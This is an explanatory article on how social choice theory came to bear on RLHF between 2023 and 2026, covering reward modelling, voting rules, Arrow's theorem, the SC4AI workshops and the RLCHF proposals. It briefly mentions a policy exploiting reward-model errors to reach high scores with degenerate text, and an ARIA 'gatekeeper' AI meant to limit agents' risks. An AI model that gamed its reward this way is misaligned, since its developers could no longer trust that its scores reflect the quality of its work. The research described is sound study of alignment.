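# The 2023 to 2025 calls to base RLHF and the setting of AI values on social choice theory

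## Preference training and the theory of voting

Large language models first learn to predict text. Their developers then train them further on human judgments of their answers, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare a model's answers to the same prompt. Engineers fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single number, to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers.

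Between 2023 and 2025 a number of social choice theorists and machine learning researchers argued that this procedure is a collective decision and that the theory of voting should guide it. Suppose that one annotator prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one. A single reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so whoever fits the model settles the disagreement, knowingly or not. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the work that followed, argue that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward model goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, listed questions this raises, including who judges the outputs, by what criteria, and how to combine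 their judgments. The claim applies only where annotators disagree, and Halpern and colleagues grant that ordinary RLHF has succeeded on tasks where they largely agree.

A few authors proposed or examined voting as a basis for machine ethics before 2023, including Vincent Conitzer and colleagues in 2017, Mahendra Prasad in 2018 and Seth Baum in 2020. They wrote before RLHF became the usual way to train chatbots.

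### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats this account as the canonical form of the RLHF pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. They wrote examples of good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. All later stages of the pipeline build on this fine-tuned model.

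The researchers next sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt and had an annotator rank them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so an annotator who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons. The dataset for this step contained about 33,000 prompts.

To turn comparisons into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(y) for the reward of response y to some fixed prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

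P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the model gives the losing response a much higher score than the winning one.

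The formula assumes that every response has one true reward, the same for all annotators, and that an annotator who picks the response with the lower reward does so because of random noise. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer y and 40 prefer y′. The fitted reward gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41, whether all 100 lean mildly towards y and would each choose it six times in ten, or 60 firmly want y and 40 just as firmly want y′. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual approach as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Rawat concludes that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who compared what, and on the statistical model and loss function the engineers chose, rather than a neutral "human preference".

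In the last step the engineers train the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. They look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those the annotators judged. Without it, Rawat notes, the policy exploits errors in the reward model and reaches high scores with degenerate text.

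In the ideal case, the exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/λ). The result for the 60–40 split depends heavily on λ. Suppose that y and y′ are the only possible responses and that the base model produces them equally often. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives y 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With λ = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives y 98% of the time. The response that the other 40 annotators preferred almost disappears from the model's output, although the reward model is the same. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the rewards.

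Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the policy on the comparisons in one stage, with an implicit reward derived from the policy's own probabilities. Rawat points out that this method has the same aggregation problem, because it still fits a single Bradley–Terry score to everyone's choices.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, roughly the rate that an earlier summarisation project had found among researchers. This figure does not show whether the disagreements came from carelessness, hard cases or conflicting values. The training data could not settle the question either, because only one annotator judged most comparisons, to limit costs. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models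 on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The small drop suggests that the annotators had much in common, but OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result was influenced by mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They also doubted that the average annotator is always the right target. They suggested what amounts to a weighted vote, in which the judgments of annotators from a minority group might count for more when a text heavily affects that group.

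### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant of RLHF, developed at Anthropic, in which written principles replace part of the human judgment. The researchers prompt a model to criticise its own response to a provocative request using a principle and then rewrite it, and they fine-tune a model on the rewritten responses. In a second stage, a model receives two responses and a principle and picks the less harmful response. These choices replace human comparisons of harmlessness in fitting the reward model, and the rest is ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness and kept 135,296 human ones for helpfulness. The constitution, their list of principles, had 16 entries for each stage, and the procedure drew one at random for every comparison, so the reward model blends 16 standards that may conflict.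 The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Conitzer and colleagues accordingly argue that writing the constitution raises the aggregation question again, since someone must still decide who has a say in it and how to combine what they ask for.

### Three voting rules and one set of ballots

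In *Social Choice Theory*, List defines the field as the study of collective decision procedures. In the simplest setting, each person in a group ranks a set of options. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns those rankings into a collective ranking, score or choice. The options may be candidates, public policies, or responses to a prompt, in which case the annotators are the voters.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which shows why the choice of rule matters:

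| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option earns two points from each voter who ranks it first, one from each who ranks it second, and none from those who rank it third. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, for 20 points. B has 9 and 6, for 24. C has only 6 first places but 13 second places, for 25. The Borda ranking is C, B, A.

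Instant runoff counts only first places and removes the option with the fewest in each round. C has 6 first places, against 8 for A and 9 for B, so it drops out first. Its six votes go to whichever remaining option each voter ranks higher, four to A and two to B, and A wins the last round by 12 to 11. The final ranking is A, B, C, which puts Borda's first choice last.

Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head contests:

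- A beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- B beats C by 13 to 10.
- C beats A by 15 to 8.

No ranking can agree with all three results, because they form a cycle. Ranked pairs accepts results in order of margin, largest first, and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A (margin 7) and B over C (margin 3), then skips A over B (margin 1). The ranking is B, C, A, so three reputable rules have produced three different winners from the same ballots.

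Majority preferences can form a circle even when every voter's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Three voters are enough to produce one. If they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. There is then no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head to head.

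A reward model cannot represent a cycle because its scores are numbers, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 23 ballots must therefore get at least one of the three majorities wrong. The head-to-head results also suggest how the model will rank the options. An option's Borda count is the sum of its votes in its two contests, which is 25 for C (15 and 10), 24 for B (11 and 13) and 20 for A (12 and 8). Dividing this count by the 46 votes an option could have received gives its Borda score, the average share of voters who prefer it to one of its rivals. The scores are 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a fitted reward model ranks responses by exactly this score.

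### Arrow's theorem

When rules conflict, one needs a way to judge them. Condorcet, his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and their successors examined particular rules and looked for their properties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. Social choice theorists call such properties axioms. Arrow took his conditions to be value judgments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, although the word "axiom" suggests a self-evident truth. A critic may reject one of them without making a logical error.

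His theorem concerns rules that turn a list of individual rankings, one from each person and with ties allowed, into a collective relation between the options. It uses five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
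- Weak Pareto: if every person strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking places x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. If everyone compares those two in the same way in two lists of rankings, the rule must order them in the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

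Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people faces three or more options. With only two options, simple majority voting satisfies them all, so *Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, states the theorem for societies with more than two alternatives.

Majority voting on each pair of options respects independence, since each result depends only on how voters rank that pair, but it can produce cycles. The Borda count never produces a cycle but violates independence, as a small change to the 23 ballots shows. If two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C, then A rises to 22 points, C falls to 23, and B stays at 24. B has overtaken C, although no voter has changed their preference between the two. Instant runoff and ranked pairs also violate independence under other changes to these ballots.

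Much of the later literature is about what becomes possible when a condition is relaxed. In Conitzer and colleagues' summary of this work, a rule that works from rankings can avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes only if independence is weakened, so that the collective order of two options can depend partly on how people rank other options. Many rules then qualify, including the three above.

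Arrow also restricted the information a rule may use. It can use the order in which each person ranks the options, but not how strongly anyone feels, because Arrow saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. An annotator's comparison likewise records which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much. Whether the theorem therefore limits what preference training can achieve is disputed.

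## What brought the two fields together in 2023

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, where an engineer can usually state what success is, such as completing a movement with the least energy. The researchers who built RLHF did not start from the theory of voting. Early RLHF work, including a well-known 2017 paper, trained agents on control problems. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. Other groups then used it for summarising and question answering, and by 2023 developers were using it on general-purpose chatbots. The optimisation methods changed little, although the goal was now to produce answers that people approve of.

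In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues described reward modelling, given enough feedback, as neutral between ethical theories and between legal or social frameworks. Lambert and colleagues point out that whoever builds an application must then decide whose preferences to include and how to weigh them. By mid-2023 those decisions fell to a few large companies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with RLHF.

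The commercial use of RLHF explains the timing better than any new result about voting does. When earlier writers discussed voting and machine ethics, combining many people's judgments to decide how an AI should behave was still largely hypothetical. By 2023 companies were doing this in widely used products, with a method that engineers had first developed for other purposes.

### Two critiques of the single reward model

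In July 2023, Casper and 31 colleagues published a survey of RLHF's problems. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would take something other than RLHF. They classify the choice of annotators as tractable. About half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of those Anthropic hired were white. A developer could recruit a more representative group. They consider fitting one reward function to that group's judgments a fundamental problem.

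Casper and colleagues start from the usual formal description of RLHF, which includes only one human. Real projects pool the judgments of many people, and three such projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%, either among annotators or between annotators and researchers. Another study found distinct clusters in the feedback. A formula for one person can treat such differences only as noise. Casper and colleagues conclude that when preferences differ, the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out.

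This description is accurate when there are only two responses. With three or more, fitted rewards can also go against a majority, as the example with 23 voters showed. The worry about minorities applies in both cases, because a single ranking hides their disagreement.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues also cite a 2016 proof that binary preferences, without additional context, are not enough to identify a mixture of different reward functions. A developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison may therefore be unable to work out which groups cast which votes.

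The other point is that pairwise comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose that annotators always give responses of type A a value of 1. They give type B a value of 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. A wins 60% of direct comparisons, even though B has an average value of 4. Casper and colleagues use the example for merits that annotators miss, but the arithmetic is the same if 40% of people value B at 10 and the rest value it at 0.

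Casper and colleagues list several partial remedies: algorithms that model each annotator separately, models tuned to individuals, and more sophisticated aggregation methods. They argue that none of these can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They compare RLHF with democratic systems, which also generally fail to satisfy everyone's preferences, but which people tend to accept more readily than less democratic alternatives. They therefore call for using social choice theory to analyse whether RLHF's way of combining preferences is normatively acceptable. A more accurate reward model would not settle this question of legitimacy. They also want companies to disclose how they selected annotators and whether they modelled disagreement as noise.

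Casper and colleagues mean less by "fundamental" than it may seem. They rule out a complete solution with one reward function, but they suggest that reward models that allow for several kinds of preference could reduce the problem. They also admit that the line between their two categories is not sharp.

Lambert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion three months later through intellectual history, starting with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They distinguish the assumptions theorists state from the presumptions practitioners adopt without stating them. One presumption is that a developer can represent many users' preferences in one model by aggregating and comparing their individual utilities.

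Their history shows where this step lacks support. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s shows that, under certain conditions, one person's choices can be described as maximising the expected value of a numerical utility. Combining several people's utilities also requires comparing utilities between people, which Arrow rejected, and economists disagree about whether such comparisons are possible. Lambert and colleagues mention the economist John Harsanyi, who challenged results such as Arrow's by assuming that they are. They argue that RLHF aggregates preferences less rigorously than economics does.

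They turn this into questions for developers. How many people does it take to represent a population? Do engineers treat disagreement as noise or as a signal? Should an instruction about healthcare count the same as one about food? Their remedies, which do not include an aggregation rule, are mostly forms of openness: publishing more information about reward models, designing tests for them, and telling users which preferences a model is meant to have. Developers had rarely released reward models, so outsiders could not examine the step at which values enter the system.

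Thomas Krendl Gilbert co-wrote both critiques, so they are not independent, and neither tested an alternative way of aggregating. Lambert and colleagues published only two months before the first joint workshop, probably too late to have prompted it, so their paper is better evidence that the concern was spreading than of what brought the two fields together.

### A field with meetings of its own

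Computational social choice was already an organised discipline when the call for a social choice analysis came. It applies computational techniques to voting and other collective procedures, and brings ideas from social choice into computing. The first workshop in its COMSOC series, held in Amsterdam in December 2006, had 80 participants, according to COMSOC's *1st International Workshop on Computational Social Choice*. The workshop has met every two years since, except that the pandemic postponed the 2020 meeting to 2021. COMSOC lists proceedings for ten meetings, the latest in 2025.

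AI researchers worked in computational social choice from the start, but on a different problem. COMSOC's statement of aims mentions people who use social choice to organise societies of artificial software agents, where the voters are programs. Conitzer and colleagues observed in 2024 that many computational social choice researchers affiliate with the AI community, yet had done little to connect their subject with the alignment of modern AI systems.

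Research followed quickly partly because the field, by then 17 years old, already had theorems and trained researchers who were used to working near AI. Its long existence does not explain why the connection came in 2023. A further prompt came when OpenAI and Anthropic began asking members of the public how their models should behave. Such projects need a way to turn many answers into one set of rules, and the workshop organisers soon listed "Democratic Inputs to AI" among their topics.

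### Berkeley, December 2023

Three people from different disciplines organised the first meeting: Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford; Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research; and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. The meeting, called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI), took place in Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. The participant list has 27 names, including the organisers.

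Nine of the participants later signed the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which does give affiliations. Besides the organisers, they were:

- Milan Mossé, a philosopher at Berkeley, and Eric Pacuit, a philosopher at the University of Maryland
- William Zwicker, a mathematician at Union College and Istanbul Bilgi University
- Rachel Freedman of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley
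- Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI
- Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models

All nine worked at universities or research institutes. The list gives no affiliations for the other 18 people, so it does not show how many people from AI companies attended. Those 18 include Mahendra Prasad, an early writer on voting and machine ethics, and Jacob Hilton, who had studied with Leo Gao and John Schulman what happens when a policy optimises a reward model too hard. They also include Saffron Huang, who was co-director of the Collective Intelligence Project by the following month.

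Lambert attended the meeting, as did Freedman and the Berkeley computer scientist Anca Dragan, who had both co-written the July survey. Their attendance is the most direct evidence that the critiques of RLHF influenced the meeting. The organisers also had their own interest in the subject, since Conitzer had worked on voting and machine ethics for years.

The position paper grew out of the discussions and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna in 2024. It has 12 authors, three of whom are not on the participant list.

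### Santiago, Detroit and Paris

The organisers turned the Berkeley meeting into a series and attached the later workshops to established AI conferences.

| Date | Place | Host conference |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 December 2023 | Berkeley | None |
| 19–20 October 2024 | Santiago de Compostela | European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) |
| 19 May 2025 | Detroit | Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) |
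| 26–27 February 2026 | Paris | Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), first day only |

SC4AI planned 12 plenary talks and three small-group sessions for the Santiago meeting. Just before it began, Heitzig (2024) reported in *Save the date 19+20 October* that about 40 participants had registered. That was half the attendance of the first COMSOC workshop, so the joint community was still small.

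Pacuit joined the organisers for the Detroit workshop. Their call listed 19 and 20 May, but the workshop page, which SC4AI updated afterwards, lists only 19 May. In a February 2025 reply to Holliday (2025), in *SC4AI'25*, Heitzig wrote that "the topic is hot" and that the position paper ranked third among social choice papers of 2024 on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. He did not say how the papers were ranked, and he was advertising a deadline, but the claim fits the growth in related meetings.

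The dates given for Paris differ because the workshop had two parts. The *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)* covers an afternoon of six talks at the conference. Heitzig (2026) announced a second part in *Call for participation*, to be held the next morning at a Paris university and free to attend. That session was to open with short introductions to AI safety and social choice, so the organisers still expected people who knew only one of the two fields.

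The official topic lists show little of how the subject developed, because the organisers used the same eight examples for Santiago, Detroit and Paris. Only one example mentions reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. Others include rules for steering AI systems at a higher level, the formal representation of values and software for eliciting preferences, so the series was about more than RLHF from 2024 onwards.

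The talks have changed more. A month after Berkeley, *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, 2024) raised general questions about who should give feedback and how to weigh it. In the Paris programme, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy address enforcing axioms under "loss-based rules", a technical question about the kind of fitting that produces a reward model. Suvadip Sana and colleagues offer quantitative relaxations of Arrow's axioms, so that each condition can be met to a degree rather than simply met or not. Brandon Amos and colleagues apply social choice at inference time, when a trained model produces its answers, to represent different viewpoints.

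Other speakers on the Paris programme question the objective itself. Sven Neth's talk is called "Against Optimization", and Heitzig and Ram Potham propose softly maximising measures of long-term human power. The second morning includes a talk by Holliday and Kraiczy, from a funded project, on combining people's preferences about safety. These programmes are preliminary, so they show what the organisers had accepted, which may differ from what the audience heard.

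The group keeps in touch between workshops through a mailing list, where SC4AI invites announcements of events, jobs, funding and publications. The list's archive had 37 conversations at one count, which is light traffic, and its owners were planning a monthly online seminar.

### From rewards to acceptable risk

Members also learned of possible funding through the mailing list. On 31 January 2024 Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told them that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, had published plans for a research programme that included social choice theory among its methods. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had told Heitzig that he was interested in working with the group. Heitzig saw a chance to take part in AI safety work "that is not RLHF". The collaboration had already begun by then, almost two months after Berkeley,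 but the funding helped to widen its subject.

ARIA then invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on fitting such AI systems into society. The call (ARIA, 2024) offered a total of £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA's listed grants include *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach*, led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. His team includes Heitzig and Holliday, as well as Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg and Davide Grossi.

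ARIA's programme envisaged a "gatekeeper" AI that would limit the risks from AI agents. A gatekeeper needs a specification of what is safe enough, but people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and under which conditions. Brill's team set out to collect people's judgments on these questions, rather than on the quality of a chatbot's answers, and combine them into a specification.

One result is *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a September 2026 paper on collective consent. It credits ARIA and the project in its acknowledgments and thanks the reviewers of a social choice workshop at the 2026 conference on Economics and Computation, so the work involves theorists as well as AI safety researchers.

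*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), published in May, sets out a similar problem in more detail. Before anyone deploys an AI system for a given purpose, the people affected state minimum conditions for their approval. For software that filters job applications, one condition might be a sufficiently low level of bias. The group must then make two decisions:

- Which measures should the system have to satisfy? The paper treats this as the election of a committee, in which voters choose a small set from many candidates and the rule can give different groups fair representation.
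- What score should it have to reach on each measure? Here the paper suggests procedures based on the median, the middle value when all proposals stand in order.

The median suits thresholds because someone who already wants a limit above it cannot raise it by asking for more. Suppose five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%. The median is 3% and the mean is 4%. If the last person exaggerates and proposes 100%, the mean rises to 22% but the median stays at 3%. According to the paper, choosing the measures and their thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, remains an open problem. The paper also argues that each use of a system needs its own authorisation, because people may accept for one purpose what they would refuse for another.

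This is a more familiar kind of voting problem than reward modelling, because the options are explicit, people know they are setting a rule, and an outsider can inspect the result. It also leaves more work to do, since someone must still build a system that meets the thresholds and show that it does.

ARIA, the funder, has since changed the direction of its *Safeguarded AI* programme in response to rapid advances in AI, according to the programme's current page. The programme now has two areas, one for mathematical tools that help AI agents produce formally verified work and one for applications in cybersecurity. ARIA had earlier planned another £1 million for research on the societal impact of these systems, but the new structure makes continued support for social choice work less certain.

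### The subject spreads to other meetings

By 2026 researchers no longer depended on one workshop series. Mattei's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced the third Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bremen. The workshop's page, *About the Workshop*, lists RLHF and language models beside older subjects such as matching, fair division and participatory budgeting. Pivato's *Summer School in Vienna* (2026) advertised a July school to the mailing list, with lectures by Edith Elkind on preference aggregation in RLHF and by Martin Lackner on the collective control of AI. The survey by Halpern and colleagues appeared in the newsletter of SIGecom, the professional group for economics and computation.

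In May 2026, the Bellairs workshop in Barbados was about social choice and learning for the first time, a good indication of how far theorists had taken up the topic. Earlier meetings in the series, which began in 2007 at a research institute owned by McGill University, had covered subjects such as combinatorial optimisation and algorithmic game theory. Five of the 17 participants had been in Berkeley in 2023: Holliday, Ben Armstrong, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin. The others included Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Evi Micha of the University of Southern California and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford.

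The programme, McGill University's *Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning* (2026), set aside most afternoons for joint work on open problems. Koyejo opened with a talk on how developers can game the leaderboards that rank AI models, which he treated as a social choice problem. Kraiczy presented the work on axioms and loss-based rules that she had brought to Paris, and Gölz asked whether preference optimisation optimises for people's preferences. Other talks, on stable matching and the fair division of goods, had no evident link to AI.

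## The case for designing preference aggregation openly

In ordinary RLHF, engineers combine conflicting judgments when they fit the reward model, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues call the result an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation. They argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, explain it openly, and use what theorists have learned about such rules since the 1950s. They recommend no particular voting rule, and their argument does not depend on one being the best. It assumes that developers cannot avoid aggregating preferences and will do it better knowingly than by default.

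The paper's 12 authors include alignment researchers, such as Stuart Russell, Rachel Freedman and Nathan Lambert, as well as voting theorists. None listed a commercial AI developer as an employer, so the proposal came from outside the companies that would have to adopt it.

### Three expected benefits

Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled procedure to produce a fairer system because it would take account of a broader group of people. They also expect it to bring more accurate feedback on questions of fact and wider acceptance among the people the system affects.

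The claim about accuracy draws on research into "epistemic democracy", which studies voting as a way to settle factual questions. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a statement is true, and their errors are independent. A majority of three annotators is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. The gain disappears if everyone makes the same mistakes, and a majority does worse than an individual if each person is right less than half the time. Recruiting people with different backgrounds may therefore help more than recruiting more people. Conitzer and colleagues similarly say that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

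They did not test any of the three benefits. The claim about fairness is partly a matter of definition, since they equate a fairer system with one that reflects more people's input. They offer no data on whether people would accept the result more readily, which is an empirical question.

They do answer one objection, that feedback from more varied people may be inconsistent and make the system erratic. Suppose everyone agrees that a model should give a response if and only if it is both safe and helpful. One annotator thinks a response is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both. A majority then considers the response safe and a majority considers it helpful, but a majority also wants the model to withhold it.

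Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theorists have studied such problems for decades and know how to avoid them. One common method picks the consistent verdict closest to what people reported. In this example, the three annotators make nine judgments in total about safety, helpfulness and whether to give the response. "Safe and helpful, so give it", "safe but unhelpful" and "helpful but unsafe" each contradict four of the nine, while "neither safe nor helpful" contradicts five. The method rules out an incoherent verdict but leaves a three-way tie, so someone still has to choose a tie-breaking rule, and that rule determines whether the user gets the response.

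### Options, voters and ballots

Before anyone can vote, someone must decide what the options are, who votes, and what a ballot looks like. The law settles most of this for a public election, but Conitzer and colleagues treat all three as open design questions for a chatbot.

In principle the options could be all possible settings of a model's parameters, but nobody could compare those. Most RLHF projects offer annotators a few responses to a prompt. A developer could instead treat every possible response as an option and let annotators write the one they would like. The options could also be probability distributions over responses, since language models already answer with some randomness. Varying the answer to a controversial question might be fairer than always giving the same one, which would leave out the same considerations every time. A developer could also use a voting rule that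 elects several winners, as in a committee election, and show the user a short list of typical answers.

To decide who should vote, Conitzer and colleagues start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. If a developer cannot ask all of them, it could select a sample the way organisers choose members of a citizens' assembly. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals might need people to speak for them. Existing projects had mostly found annotators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which do not guarantee that the annotators resemble the people affected.

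Feedback should be natural to give, informative about a person's values, and usable in training. Open-ended comments meet the first two conditions, but were hard to train on with the methods of 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy to do and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about anyone's values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose among formats, such as rankings, approximate ratings or written comments, and using a language model to convert them all into ratings.

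People's answers may also differ from their considered views because of how a question is worded or how they feel about answering it. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that it is always wise for a developer to correct for such effects, since a correction could discard valuable information and a developer could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback

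Their first proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), adds an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. One version combines people's rankings:

1. A jury of annotators ranks the same set of responses to a prompt.
2. An aggregation rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking.
3. Engineers convert the collective ranking into pairwise comparisons and fit the reward model to them.
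4. They train the language model on the rewards as usual.

The choice of rule can completely change the training data. Suppose the jury is the group of 23 voters from the earlier example. The Borda count gives the ranking C, B, A, so the reward model learns that C beats B, C beats A and B beats A. Instant runoff gives A, B, C, which reverses all three comparisons.

In this version outsiders can check which rule the developer used, but the reward model no longer receives information about the size of a majority. A response that wins by 12 votes to 11 produces the same training comparison as one that wins 23 to 0. The method also costs more. OpenAI used one annotator for most InstructGPT comparisons to save money. With the same number of rankings, a jury of nine could cover only about 3,700 of the 33,000 prompts.

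The other version of RLCHF combines ratings instead of rankings. Engineers train a model to predict how a person with certain features would rate a response. Conitzer and colleagues do not specify the features, which might include age or religion. The engineers then create a large sample of feature profiles that matches the stakeholder population and predict a rating for each profile. The reward for a response y is

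r(y) = W(r₁(y), …, r_N(y)),

where r₁(y) to r_N(y) are the predicted ratings and W is a welfare function, a formula that turns many people's ratings into one. Suppose four people would rate one response 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another response 6, 6, 6 and 6. If W is the average, the first response wins by 7 to 6. If W is the lowest rating, the second wins by 6 to 1. The developer must decide openly how much weight to give the person who strongly dislikes the first response.

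This version can correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators because the profiles can still match the population. But it depends on good predictions for people who never gave feedback. It also predicts the same rating for any two people with the same features, so it leaves their disagreements out of the vote. And averaging ratings assumes that a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another, which Arrow rejected.

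### Simulated collective decisions

The second proposal uses predicted ratings as votes instead of calculating rewards from them. For each prompt, engineers predict how a representative sample of people would rate several responses. A voting rule then picks a winner, and the engineers fine-tune the language model to imitate the winning responses. This replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct output.

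Conitzer and colleagues also describe a more radical design that holds a vote each time someone uses the system. The model generates several candidate responses to the user's prompt, a separate model predicts how the sampled people would rate each one, and the user receives the winner. A developer could change the voting rule or the sample without retraining the language model. However, every answer requires extra computation. With 10 candidates and 1,000 simulated people, the system needs 10,000 ratings.

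In this design, the candidates come from a language model that has only learned to predict text and has had no fine-tuning. Conitzer and colleagues note that such models may produce repetitive or harmful text. Choosing the best candidate by vote doesn't help much if all the candidates are poor, so a developer would probably want to combine the vote with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Principles as voters

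Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, with each principle ranking a model's possible responses. Philosophers of science have used the same idea to study how scientists choose between theories, treating virtues such as simplicity and accuracy as voters whose rankings may differ.

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each comparison. This is like choosing one voter at random to decide the outcome. Treating principles as voters would mean applying all of them to each comparison and combining the results with a stated rule.

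Conitzer and colleagues outline a system that combines this idea with human feedback. Annotators rank responses and justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. From these data, the system learns to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine the ratings into an overall score. Members of the public could choose the list of principles in an earlier vote. This design, which is still only a sketch, would give a clearer record of why a response scored well than a single reward does.

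### Whether every annotator should count equally

Most democratic voting rules satisfy anonymity, which means the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. This rules out dictatorship and any system in which some people's votes count for more. Conitzer and colleagues do not insist on anonymity for AI, and they leave open whether the norms of democratic elections should apply, because some annotators may have more experience or better records than others, and some may simply repeat what others think.

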